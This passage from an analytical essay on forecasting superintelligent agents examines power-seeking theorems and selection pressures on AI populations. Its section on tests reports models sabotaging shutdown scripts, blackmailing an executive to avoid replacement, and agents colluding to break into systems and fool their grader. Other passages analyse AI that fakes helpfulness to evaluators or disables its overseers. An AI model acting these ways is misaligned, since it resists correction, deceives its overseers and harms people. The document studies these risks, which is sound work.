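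This is good advice for an AI designer, because wrongly ignoring a warning may cause a disaster, while wrongly heeding it only wastes some effort. It is much less useful to a forecaster. The failed proposals show that a danger is hard to rule out, which supports the claim that it could occur, but not that it very likely would. The people who found the flaws were also defending the thesis. A forecaster who assigns the stronger claim a high probability still has to argue for it.

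Armstrong and colleagues suggested that Omohundro's work could also serve as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves. A designer could then explain how a particular AI departs from the model and whether this makes the AI safer.

### Counting the goals

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back. The left door leads only to outcome A, while the right door lets the agent choose outcome B, C or D. If the agent wants exactly one of the four outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the one it wants, there is a three in four chance that the right door is the best choice.

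The result also holds for an agent that values more than one outcome. Suppose it values the outcomes at 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to A, B, C and D, and A gets the 10 in only six of them. In the other 18, the best outcome is on the right. Any four different numbers give the same split.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into a general theory. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that move the agent from one to another and a reward for each state. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

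POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the one before. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite for a very patient agent.

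If every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that can only stay where it is has a power of ½. An agent that can pick the best of n states and remain there has a power of n/(n + 1). In the example, the left corridor therefore has a power of ½ and the right corridor ¾. (This ¾ is an average reward. It happens to equal the share of goals for which going right is best.)

Their main result applies when one set of options contains a copy of another, as B, C and D contain a copy of A. The larger set is then at least as good for at least half of the ways of reassigning any given rewards. These models usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the share from a half to at least three-quarters in a small example. It adds that perhaps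 only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once. The door example gives the same figure if the right corridor has 999,999 exits.

The count works only if the agent is patient. If γ is zero, the agent cares only about the next state, so it compares one corridor with the other and is equally likely to choose either. The forecaster also has to decide which outcomes differ in ways the agent cares about. If B, C and D are the same room painted in three colours, and the agent doesn't care about colour, there are only two outcomes and going right is best for only half the goals.

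But the count depends most on how goals are distributed. Suppose training gives an agent a 90% chance of wanting A and splits the remaining 10% evenly among B, C and D. Going right is then best with a probability of only 10%. The theorem still holds, because the 90% could go to B, C or D instead, and three of these four versions favour the right door. But a forecaster needs to know which version training produced, and the theorem doesn't establish that. Turner and colleagues say that what optimal agents tend to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about their goals, and that they expect later work to extend the theory to systems people train in practice.

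### Gallow's even odds

Gallow grants the orthogonality thesis and asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires. He treats them as a random draw in which no possible world is better on average than any other, good surprises are as likely as bad ones, and how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes the others. Then, in any single decision between two acts, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This includes a choice between surviving and being destroyed, provided no further choices follow.

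With three or more acts, some are more likely to be best than others. Suppose two acts each have a certain result and a third could lead to any of a million equally likely worlds. The average value of those million worlds is almost certain to be close to average, so the third act is best only if both certain results are worse than average. The chance of this is ½ × ½, or 25%, which leaves each of the other acts a 37.5% chance of being best. Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less to chance. The bias doesn't obviously favour survival, because a new and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by keeping itself running. An agent that improves its own mind may also do so if it can't foresee what it will then decide.

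Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. The second bias explains why his even odds are consistent with the door example, where an agent that goes right gets to choose again. But having more choices isn't the same as having more resources or power over people. An agent that got rid of humanity would have more matter to work with but nobody left to trade with, talk to or study. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

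Clark gives the defenders' best reply, which is to stop drawing goals at random. If a goal needs the agent to run for another ten years, a shutdown after five makes success less likely. This follows from the goal itself, however rare or common such goals are. Clark admits that the argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so isn't a prediction. The reply also depends on premise 4, because it covers only goals that need the agent to keep running. It does show that Gallow's even odds shouldn't be read as a forecast for an agent whose goal we know.

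### When power has no single scale

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tries to identify what is true in the convergence thesis. It measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities the agent can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. It will almost certainly choose the first if that position extends what it can do in every direction.

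Gallow had called claims of this kind true but uninteresting, because ways of achieving your ends without sacrificing anything are useful by definition. Tarsney answers that an agent may also accept risks to gain power. Suppose its present position is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful one is worth 0.8, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. It will make the attempt as long as the chance of failure is below 25%.

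However, real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. The table shows how two agents with different goals would value these options.

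| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy agent wants to avoid the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard agent wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. No definition of power ranks the two options in a way that predicts both choices.

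Agents are easier to predict when they could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No option can be better than that for an expected-utility maximiser. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, except, as Tarsney notes, to agents that already expect to do very well without it. In the table, being able to give any outcome a probability of 99% would raise the hard agent's prospects from 0.25 to 0.99, but the easy agent could already get everything it wanted by ruling out one outcome. Convergence is therefore more useful to a forecaster who expects a single agent to have a good chance of controlling the world than to one who expects many agents to hold each other in check.

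Defenders can reply that they don't need a complete ranking, because they worry only about agents that could take over. Tarsney himself writes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That chance is a good reason to take precautions, but it is little help to someone who must predict what the agent will do.

Even an agent that wants power may not want to take it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so a forecaster has to compare the agent's goal with everyone else's.

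### From wanting power to taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on catastrophe tend to treat as one. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that these agents would pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he likes to be paid, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

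Many people defend the strongest claim by arguing that AIs will have misaligned goals, meaning goals that people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but this gives it no reason to take over the world. Training has sometimes produced unintended goals, as in a program that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. But Thorstad argues that no known case comes close to the misalignment that the strongest claim requires, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. He also told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, which is some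 evidence against the crudest stories about misaligned AI, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do when a harmful act would help it finish a task.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point. States seek power, but a state needn't destroy all its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

Thorstad's strongest objection to Turner's theorem replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the example with the doors, if 97 ways of counting sheep replace A behind the left one, going left is best for 97 goals in 100. If such counts predict what agents do, we can make agents safe by building enough Dreamlands. But a sensible agent might treat all 97 as the same dull outcome, and then we can infer little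 from the number of states about what it will choose, including when it faces shutdown.

A defender could say that the four original outcomes were meant to differ in ways that matter. A running agent can bring about many different futures, while an agent that someone has shut down gets only one. That answer is reasonable, but which differences matter depends on the agent's goals, so the defender can no longer claim that the forecaster needs to know nothing about them.

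Thorstad also asks why an agent's behavior should depend on goals it doesn't have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more ways to make him a criminal, but none of this makes him more likely to rob her. Likewise, even imperfect training might reliably teach an agent to prefer its own shutdown to harming people. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar had already answered part of this in 2023 by considering only the goals that would have scored well in training. They argued that an agent with one of these goals is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. As Clark notes, their argument is about a model, and no one has yet shown that trained systems acquire their goals that way.

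*The Veto Variable* argues that an agent's care for people doesn't guarantee that they stay in control. Suppose an agent wants eight billion people to be as well off as possible, and 800 of them can override it. Killing everyone would defeat its goal. But making those 800 unable or unwilling to intervene, even if that destroyed all their welfare, would reduce the total by only one part in ten million. The agent would do it if it expected avoiding interference to raise total welfare by more than that.

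Clark's argument assumes that the agent adds up welfare across people, that only the overseers suffer, and that the agent sees no value in having anyone correct its mistakes. An agent that thought it might be wrong would have a reason to keep its overseers, and this reason wouldn't shrink as the population grew. Thorstad is right that the existing defences don't establish the strongest claim, but Clark shows that assuming the agent will care about us isn't enough to refute it either.

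### What AI systems did in tests

In 2024, the o1 model got round a broken computer-security test using a means that nobody had given it. In 2025, several groups set up tests in which protecting itself could help a model finish its work. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI, gave OpenAI's o3 model some simple maths problems and warned it that its computer would shut down before it finished them. o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

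Researchers at Google DeepMind then stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. In later tests on more models, Palisade found resistance rates of up to 97% in some conditions, and the rates again varied widely with the wording.

Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies in a simulated office. In one scenario, a model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it, and it found compromising information about him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself or its assigned goal. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being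 tested.

These results support Omohundro's weak claim, made in 2008, long before such systems existed, that a machine can resist shutdown even if nobody deliberately programmed it to. The results also weaken Thorstad's reliance on good answers in conversation, because models that can explain why blackmail is wrong still attempted it.

These test results are poor evidence about how often superintelligent agents would behave this way. The 79% rate describes one model under one set of instructions, and another sentence in the instructions reduced it to 7%. The testers also chose situations likely to produce the behavior they were looking for. The results don't identify the cause either. A model may protect itself because it wants to finish the task, because its training rewarded getting around obstacles, or because it is imitating stories about threatened machines. Each of these causes would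 lead to different behavior in a more capable agent with different training. As of August 2026, Clark still considered it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

A superintelligent agent would also face different choices from the models tested. It might have safer ways to protect itself than blackmail, or so little to fear from people that it didn't need to protect itself. It might also recognise a test and behave well until the test was over. The tests are a reason not to assume that an agent will accept shutdown, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how likely it is to resist.

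### Assumptions to state before predicting

Before inferring from scarcity that an agent will acquire something, a forecaster should answer these questions in writing:

1. What does the agent want, and at what point would more of the resource stop helping?
2. How much does it value results in the future compared with results now?
3. What else does it value that it would lose by acquiring the resource, and how much would it sacrifice?
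4. Why would its goal survive until the end of the forecast?
5. What process gives it this goal, and how probable is that result?

If a reasonable change to one of these answers reverses the prediction, the prediction comes from that answer, and the forecaster has to defend that assumption. Saying that the agent could have "almost any goal" doesn't answer the fifth question, because it leaves out how likely each goal is.

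The singleton that will draw more power than humanity drew in 2026 has a stated goal of as much computation as possible, so it never has enough. It doesn't need to be very patient to build solar panels. If a panel repays the energy used to make it every year for several decades, building one is worthwhile as long as the agent values computation a year from now more than about half as much as computation today. But a strong wish to leave the deserts and oceans undisturbed could slow it down, and a change of goal in the fifth year could stop it.

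The forecast also assumes that the singleton wants as much computation as possible. Suppose a forecaster gives the forecast a 90% chance of being right if the singleton has this goal and a 20% chance if it has a different one, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it has this goal. The chance that the singleton will draw the predicted amount of power is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. If the probability of the goal were 80%, the chance would be 76%, with the same assumptions about the Sun, the panels and the laws of physics.

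## Deciding whether selection applies

A forecast that depends on an agent's goals is only as good as the forecaster's guess about them. Selection seems to remove the need for that guess. If some kinds of behavior keep agents running and others lead to their shutdown, a forecaster can predict which kinds will be common later.

The economist Armen Alchian made this argument about firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profits, although no manager knows enough about the future to do so. Alchian thought economists could often predict the same results without this assumption. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving after the others run out of petrol, even though no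 driver planned the trip. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, without any driver changing their mind. Similarly, firms that cover their costs survive whether their managers calculated well or got lucky.

In Becker's argument about random shoppers, a higher price immediately limits what every shopper can buy. Selection changes behavior more slowly, because it must first remove the agents that behave differently. A firm can survive just by doing well enough against its actual rivals, so Alchian's argument doesn't support a forecast that surviving agents will be perfectly efficient.

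In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth proposes making this kind of reasoning mathematical by looking for theorems about what sort of agent natural selection, AI training or the pursuit of profit will produce. One of his examples is the family of theorems behind the argument that a trader could keep charging an agent with circular preferences a penny per swap. An agent that can be exploited this way does worse than some other possible agent, so all else equal we'd expect selection to favour the other one. But these theorems establish only that a better strategy exists. Selection can't spread that strategy unless some agent already uses it, someone actually exploits the agents that don't, and their losses affect which agents survive.

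### The conditions

Biologists usually give three conditions for selection, and Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, take them from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: variation, heredity and differences in propagation. A forecaster can check them with four questions:

1. Population: what are the members? They might be separate agents, copies of one agent, versions of a model, or the firms that sell them.
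2. Variation: do the members differ in the conduct that the forecast is about?
3. Inheritance: does a new member resemble the one it came from in that conduct?
4. Persistence or copying: does the conduct make a member last longer or produce more copies, or does it come along with something else that does?

Alchian's travellers meet every condition except inheritance. Access to petrol selects among them only once, because they have no successors who resemble them. With inheritance, selection repeats and small advantages build up.

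For selection to spread a trait, copies must also inherit it reliably enough. Suppose a variant produces 1% more copies than its rivals, but 2% of its copies lose the trait. Its numbers relative to its rivals are then multiplied by 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, each generation, so it declines despite its advantage.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of AI systems that differ in how much they help people. If the type that would grow fastest isn't in the population, selection can't produce it. Anyone who predicts that selection will favour agents able to evade every safeguard therefore has to explain where the first such agent comes from.

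### How many generations it takes

Suppose one agent in a million behaves in a way that gives it 1% more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of this variant to the others then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. A variant that starts with a share p₀ of the population and has an advantage s reaches half the population after

t = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / ln(1 + s)

generations. Here that comes to 13.8/0.00995, or about 1,390. For most of this time hardly anyone would notice the variant, which after 900 generations would still make up less than 1% of the population.

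The table shows how the time depends on the advantage and on the length of a generation, for a variant that starts at one in a million.

| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach half | At three months each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,390 | 347 years | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 145 | 36 years | 145 days |
| 100% | 20 | 5 years | 20 days |

The starting share matters much less than the advantage. With a 1% advantage, a variant that starts at one in a thousand instead of one in a million still needs about 690 generations. The formula also ignores chance. If "one in a million" means a single agent, its line may die out before the advantage has any effect. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a single carrier of a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of founding a line that lasts.

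Lo and Zhao prove a similar result for a population that suffers occasional shocks. If the better type starts with z₀ copies for each copy of its rival, the average number of generations it needs to catch up is at least

ln(1/z₀) / (I\* − I)

where I\* and I are the average growth rates of the two types, measured in logarithms. With one copy to a million and a 1% advantage, this minimum is again about 1,390.

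Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens after people stop penalising AI systems that don't help them. The populations began with systems that spent nearly all their effort on helping, and selection favoured less help from then on. They typically took 600 to 2,200 generations, depending on the case, to get close to their long-run behaviour. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at three months to a year. Even at three months, the change would take 150 to 550 years.

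A larger advantage shortens this, though the change can still be hard to see. In another of their examples, helping people reduces a system's growth by 5% and brings it no benefit. After 50 generations, the ratio of helpful systems to selfish ones falls to about a thirteenth of its starting value. If 99% of the systems were helpful at the start, 88% still are.

Software doesn't necessarily evolve quickly, though forecasters sometimes assume it must because copying a file takes seconds. A new copy needs a computer to run on, and if all the computers are in use, the makeup of the population changes only as fast as new copies replace old ones.

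These figures describe blind selection, in which each agent's behavior stays fixed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this with two faster processes. In the first, agents learn and pass on what they learn, so the population doesn't have to wait for a rare type to spread. In the second, each agent also generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. The second is the fastest of the three when learning works well enough.

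A superintelligent agent would probably improve itself by design and testing, so a forecaster can't rule out rapid change just because blind selection is slow. But selection then becomes less useful for forecasting, because the direction of change depends on what the agent tests for. Lo and Zhao show that if the test measures the wrong thing, more searching only brings the agent to the wrong behavior sooner. Selection by actual results might eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. To predict where such an agent will end up, we have to know what it counts as an improvement, which depends on its goals.

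### Three processes that favour different conduct

Selection applies when developers train a system. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a training loop that runs many instances of a model, carries those whose actions were rewarded into the next round and drops the rest. This selection favours whatever the scoring procedure measures, which may not be what the developer wanted.

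Customers and firms select agents by choosing which ones to keep using. A customer gives the next job to the agent that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off an agent that breaks its rules. This favours agents that seem cheap, useful and well behaved to the buyer.

When agents that copy themselves compete openly, nobody chooses which ones to keep. The agents that get more computers and prevent others from stopping them become common, whether or not this benefits people.

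The same behaviour can be irrelevant, harmful or essential to an agent's success, depending on the process that selects agents. Suppose an agent makes temporary copies of itself to finish a job and leaves them running afterwards. If the developer scores only the finished job, training neither rewards nor penalises this. Customers who pay for computing time will prefer an agent that deletes its copies. In open competition, the copies that don't delete themselves will keep running, and any that inherit this habit will spread.

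In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An independent investigation found that much of their effort went into understanding or fooling the program that graded them. Brennan and colleagues point out that if developers copy only agents that complete their task, selection favors agents that complete it even when doing so breaks a rule. The incident fits this explanation, but they add that it doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behavior.

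Selection can act on agents that need human help to replicate. Maize can't spread its own seed, but farmers transformed it by choosing which plants to sow. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) argues that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help, which is too strict as a condition for selection. Whether agents can replicate unaided does affect who or what selects them, and therefore which conduct selection favours.

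### Selfish or domesticated

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that open competition will lead companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to AIs, because those that wait for human approval will fall behind. He predicted that the AIs that spread will be the ones best at gaining resources and influence, including by deception. He calls such AIs selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own traits at the expense of others, even if they have no selfish feelings or intentions.

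Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that people have so far selected AIs much as they select domestic animals. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives the example of dogs, which have become friendly because dogs that attack people usually don't get to breed. An animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and by that standard most house cats are only partly domesticated. In the same piece, Boudry concludes that even a fierce race between AI companies is unlikely to make AIs power-hungry.

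The comparison is reassuring only if the breeders want something harmless. People have also bred dogs to attack other animals, and an army might well select AIs for aggression. Domestication can also be reversed. *Getting Back to Nature* (2019), a review of animals and plants that have gone wild again, notes that many do so even though domestication made them less fit for life in nature. Boudry and Friederich accept part of this, agreeing with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if superintelligent AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

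The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much control people have and how long they will keep it. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguished a breeder setting, in which people control reproduction, from an open ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their claim that the ability to evolve greater complexity may be a more critical milestone than human-level intelligence. He agrees that the debate pays too much attention to human-level intelligence, but thinks they overstate how close AI is to evolving dangerously.

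In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behavior, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. An AI that deceives people could also gain influence over them and use it to start replicating. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. They accepted that this ability didn't come from evolution, but it could let evolution begin outside human control.

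Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that breeders judged dogs by outward behavior for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He also denied that AIs deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring because of the trick, but a deployed language model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. He quoted Eric Drexler's observation that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

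Boudry's answer works for a model that nobody is evaluating. But developers withdraw models they catch misbehaving and build on those that seem trustworthy, so the number of successors a model has does depend on whether it fools the evaluators.

Lo and Zhao give a numerical example in which evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Genuinely helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty for seeming selfish cuts a system's growth by between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, openly selfish systems grow faster. With a penalty of 90%, systems that fake helpfulness grow fastest, because evaluators sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake and, in this model, never detect faking.

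The numbers are only illustrative, but they also count against an opposing claim. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AIs escape. In this model, control is always imperfect, yet escape never wins, and honest helpfulness wins for a wide range of penalties. Imperfect control favours evasion only if evading disadvantages a system less than complying does.

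In the same model, selection can sustain domestication because copies of an AI system can all fail at once, and people may choose to restore those that helped them. If failures occur in 5% of generations and helping reduces growth by 10%, selection favours systems that spend half their effort on helping. This assumes that people restore only helpful systems and that no system can restore itself. Once AI systems can recover well enough on their own, selection no longer favours helping at all.

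Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, supports Boudry's view with an account of where drives come from. An animal can avoid a poisonous berry without first being harmed by one, because selection among its ancestors made it spit out bitter things. Language models have no such history, so he argues that they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. This is a good reason not to assume that AIs have animal instincts, but it doesn't show that they will accept being switched off. OpenAI's o3 also lacks that evolutionary history, and it still sabotaged its shutdown in most runs of one test.

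By the end of the exchange, the two sides nearly agreed on policy. Boudry endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, while Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asked for measurable criteria for when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need controls. Boudry's reassurance that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less lethal is a weak basis for a forecast. After Australia released the myxoma virus to kill rabbits in 1950, milder strains took over, but the most common one still killed most of the rabbits that scientists infected in the laboratory.

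For today's systems, the evidence favours Boudry and Friederich, because people still decide which models to train, sell and retire. To extend this conclusion to superintelligent agents, a forecaster has to argue that people will keep that control.

### Language models in a simulated market

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues tested whether selection can change the behavior of AI agents that don't know it is happening. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, all 20 got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

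In two markets, each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the first, a wrong answer cost 500. In the second, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Bankrupt agents dropped out. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". A third group had no money, and two agents chosen at random dropped out each round. The experimenters ran each version ten times.

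| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| No money, random removal | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory or feedback, so they couldn't have planned this. Like Alchian's travellers, they continued or dropped out. Later prompts in the market with fines told the agent to double-check its work, while one later prompt in the other market began "You are a silent calculator".

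The collapse in accuracy is the most useful result for a forecaster. The second market put no price on accuracy, so a forecast based only on what the market charged for would have missed its worst effect. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, and so made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens was 0.82.

Accuracy also rose in the group without money, from 38% to 67%, perhaps because the model tends to add advice about careful work whenever it rewrites a prompt. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance. Without this comparison, readers would probably have attributed the whole increase from 37% to 94% to selection. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection, but not the longer answers in the market with fines.

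They note that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) lacked such a comparison. In that experiment, language models played a giving game over ten generations, with the better-performing half surviving each time. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, so a forecaster can't predict the outcome from the survival rule alone.

Selection worked within 25 rounds because it was extremely strong. A 1% advantage would have had no visible effect in that time. An agent lost money in the first market unless it got 80% of its answers right, and in the second unless it used fewer than 100 tokens. At first, the average agent in either market was losing over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, about 49 agents dropped out per run, enough to replace the whole population nearly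 two and a half times. In eight of the ten runs, every survivor descended from a single founder.

Simulations like this can show that a set of conditions is enough to change behavior, and they can reveal unforeseen side effects. But the experimenters built in the variation, the inheritance and the bankruptcies, so the result doesn't establish that those conditions hold elsewhere. Real customers would also abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, at least where they could check its answers, so the result is most worrying for work that nobody checks.

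### Copies that share the same fate

In November 2026, Brennan and colleagues used mostly mathematics to study how selection shapes an agent's "adjudication". This is their term for the rule by which an agent chooses between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct when it can't do both.

In their main example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. All copies of the agent in a generation face the same outcome. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m new copies, and the others produce none.

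A single copy does best by always choosing the task, since it then succeeds 80% of the time. But if all the copies do this, the whole line disappears the first time the environment rewards good conduct, which takes five generations on average. If a share f of the copies choose the task, the line's long-run growth factor per generation is

m × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2

This is highest, at 0.61m, when f is 80%. An even split gives 0.5m, and sending 99% of the copies to the task gives 0.39m. At the best split, each copy succeeds only 68% of the time.

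The result depends on the copies succeeding or failing together. If each copy had its own independent chance of reward, always choosing the task would be best for the line too. If all copies share the same outcome in half of the generations, the best share of task choices is 88%. A forecaster who expects selection to produce single-minded agents therefore has to ask whether one failure could end all the copies at once. The example treats failure as total, which is harsher than most real cases, because a company whose model breaks a rule will often retrain it instead of deleting every copy.

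Brennan and colleagues also compare ways of setting the rule. If an agent gives the task and the rule fixed weights, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule even where people never reward breaking it. An agent that learns from experience comes to match what its environment rewards, but later training that rewards only the task can undo this. Their experiments with small neural networks suggest that the training target and how much past experience the network retains both affect the result. They don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

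### When there is nothing to select

A singleton has no effective competitors, so there may be no population for selection to act on. If it wastes half its energy, no more efficient rival will replace it. The usual argument that greedy agents will replace modest ones therefore doesn't apply, and a forecaster has to predict the singleton's behavior from its goals and the resources available to it.

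But selection may have shaped the singleton before it became one. If it won a long competition against other agents, it may still have the habits that helped it win. A forecaster can use selection to predict those habits, but not that they will last, because nothing now penalises the singleton for changing them.

Selection can also begin inside a singleton. Signal delays force a very large agent to leave many decisions to its parts. If the parts copy themselves and come to differ, those that take more than their share of resources can spread. In the human body, cells that ignore the normal limits on division can grow into cancers, which kill millions of people a year despite the body's strong defences.

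Near-perfect copying could prevent this. An agent can compute a 256-bit checksum of its own code and compare it with the checksum of every copy. Only about one in 10⁷⁷ randomly damaged copies would pass this test, so the agent could make trillions of copies without expecting an undetected error. However, identical copies will start to differ if they keep learning from different experiences. The agent could solve this by always making new copies from the original, but this would discard what the other copies have learned.

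Coordination lets agents vary but stops variants from spreading. Agents might agree to limit their numbers and shut down any that exceed the limit. They would have to catch offenders early. If one agent in a million breaks the agreement, and it and its copies double in number every month while the rest of the population stays constant, offenders make up half the population after 20 months. Enforcement is hardest where messages take years to arrive, as among interstellar colonists.

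The time available may also be too short for selection to matter. The forecast that a singleton will draw more power than humanity drew in 2026 covers twenty years. If the singleton's parts do vary and a generation lasts three months, that is 80 generations, in which a variant with a 1% advantage would grow from one in a million to just over two in a million. To make up half the population by the end, it would need an advantage of about 19% in every generation. A forecaster can leave selection out of this forecast unless they have reason to expect much shorter generations or an advantage that large.

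### Signs that a forecaster hasn't checked

The forecast that superintelligent agents will end up greedy because evolution eliminates the others leaves out the population being selected. The "others" could be rival agents, earlier versions of the same agent or companies that went bankrupt, and the argument would be different for each. Forecasters often infer the character of AI products from competition between the companies that make them, but a company can win because its AI is modest and obedient.

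Another sign is the use of words such as "eventually" and "in the long run" without a generation length or size of advantage. A third is that the forecast explains why a trait would be useful but not how it would be inherited. For example, an agent may learn to hoard computers, but its successors may not inherit this behavior if its owner trains them from scratch.

An AI product can become common by luck, but some forecasters conclude from its success that its makers, or the product itself, must have had a good strategy. Alchian's travellers chose their roads at random, and those on the right road would still have looked wise. Before crediting selection, a forecaster should consider what would have happened without it, which the market experiment tested with random removals.

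Finally, a forecaster may rely on both selection and a singleton in the same argument, claiming that competition makes an agent ruthless enough to seize everything and then keeps it ruthless. The first claim might be right, but once the agent has no competitors left, the claim that it stays ruthless needs an assumption about its goals.

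## How much evidence justifies dropping a constraint

Any default assumption in a forecast could turn out to be false, so a forecaster needs a rule for when to drop it. Bayes' rule, which Benthall applied to an agent's learning, works here too. It is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

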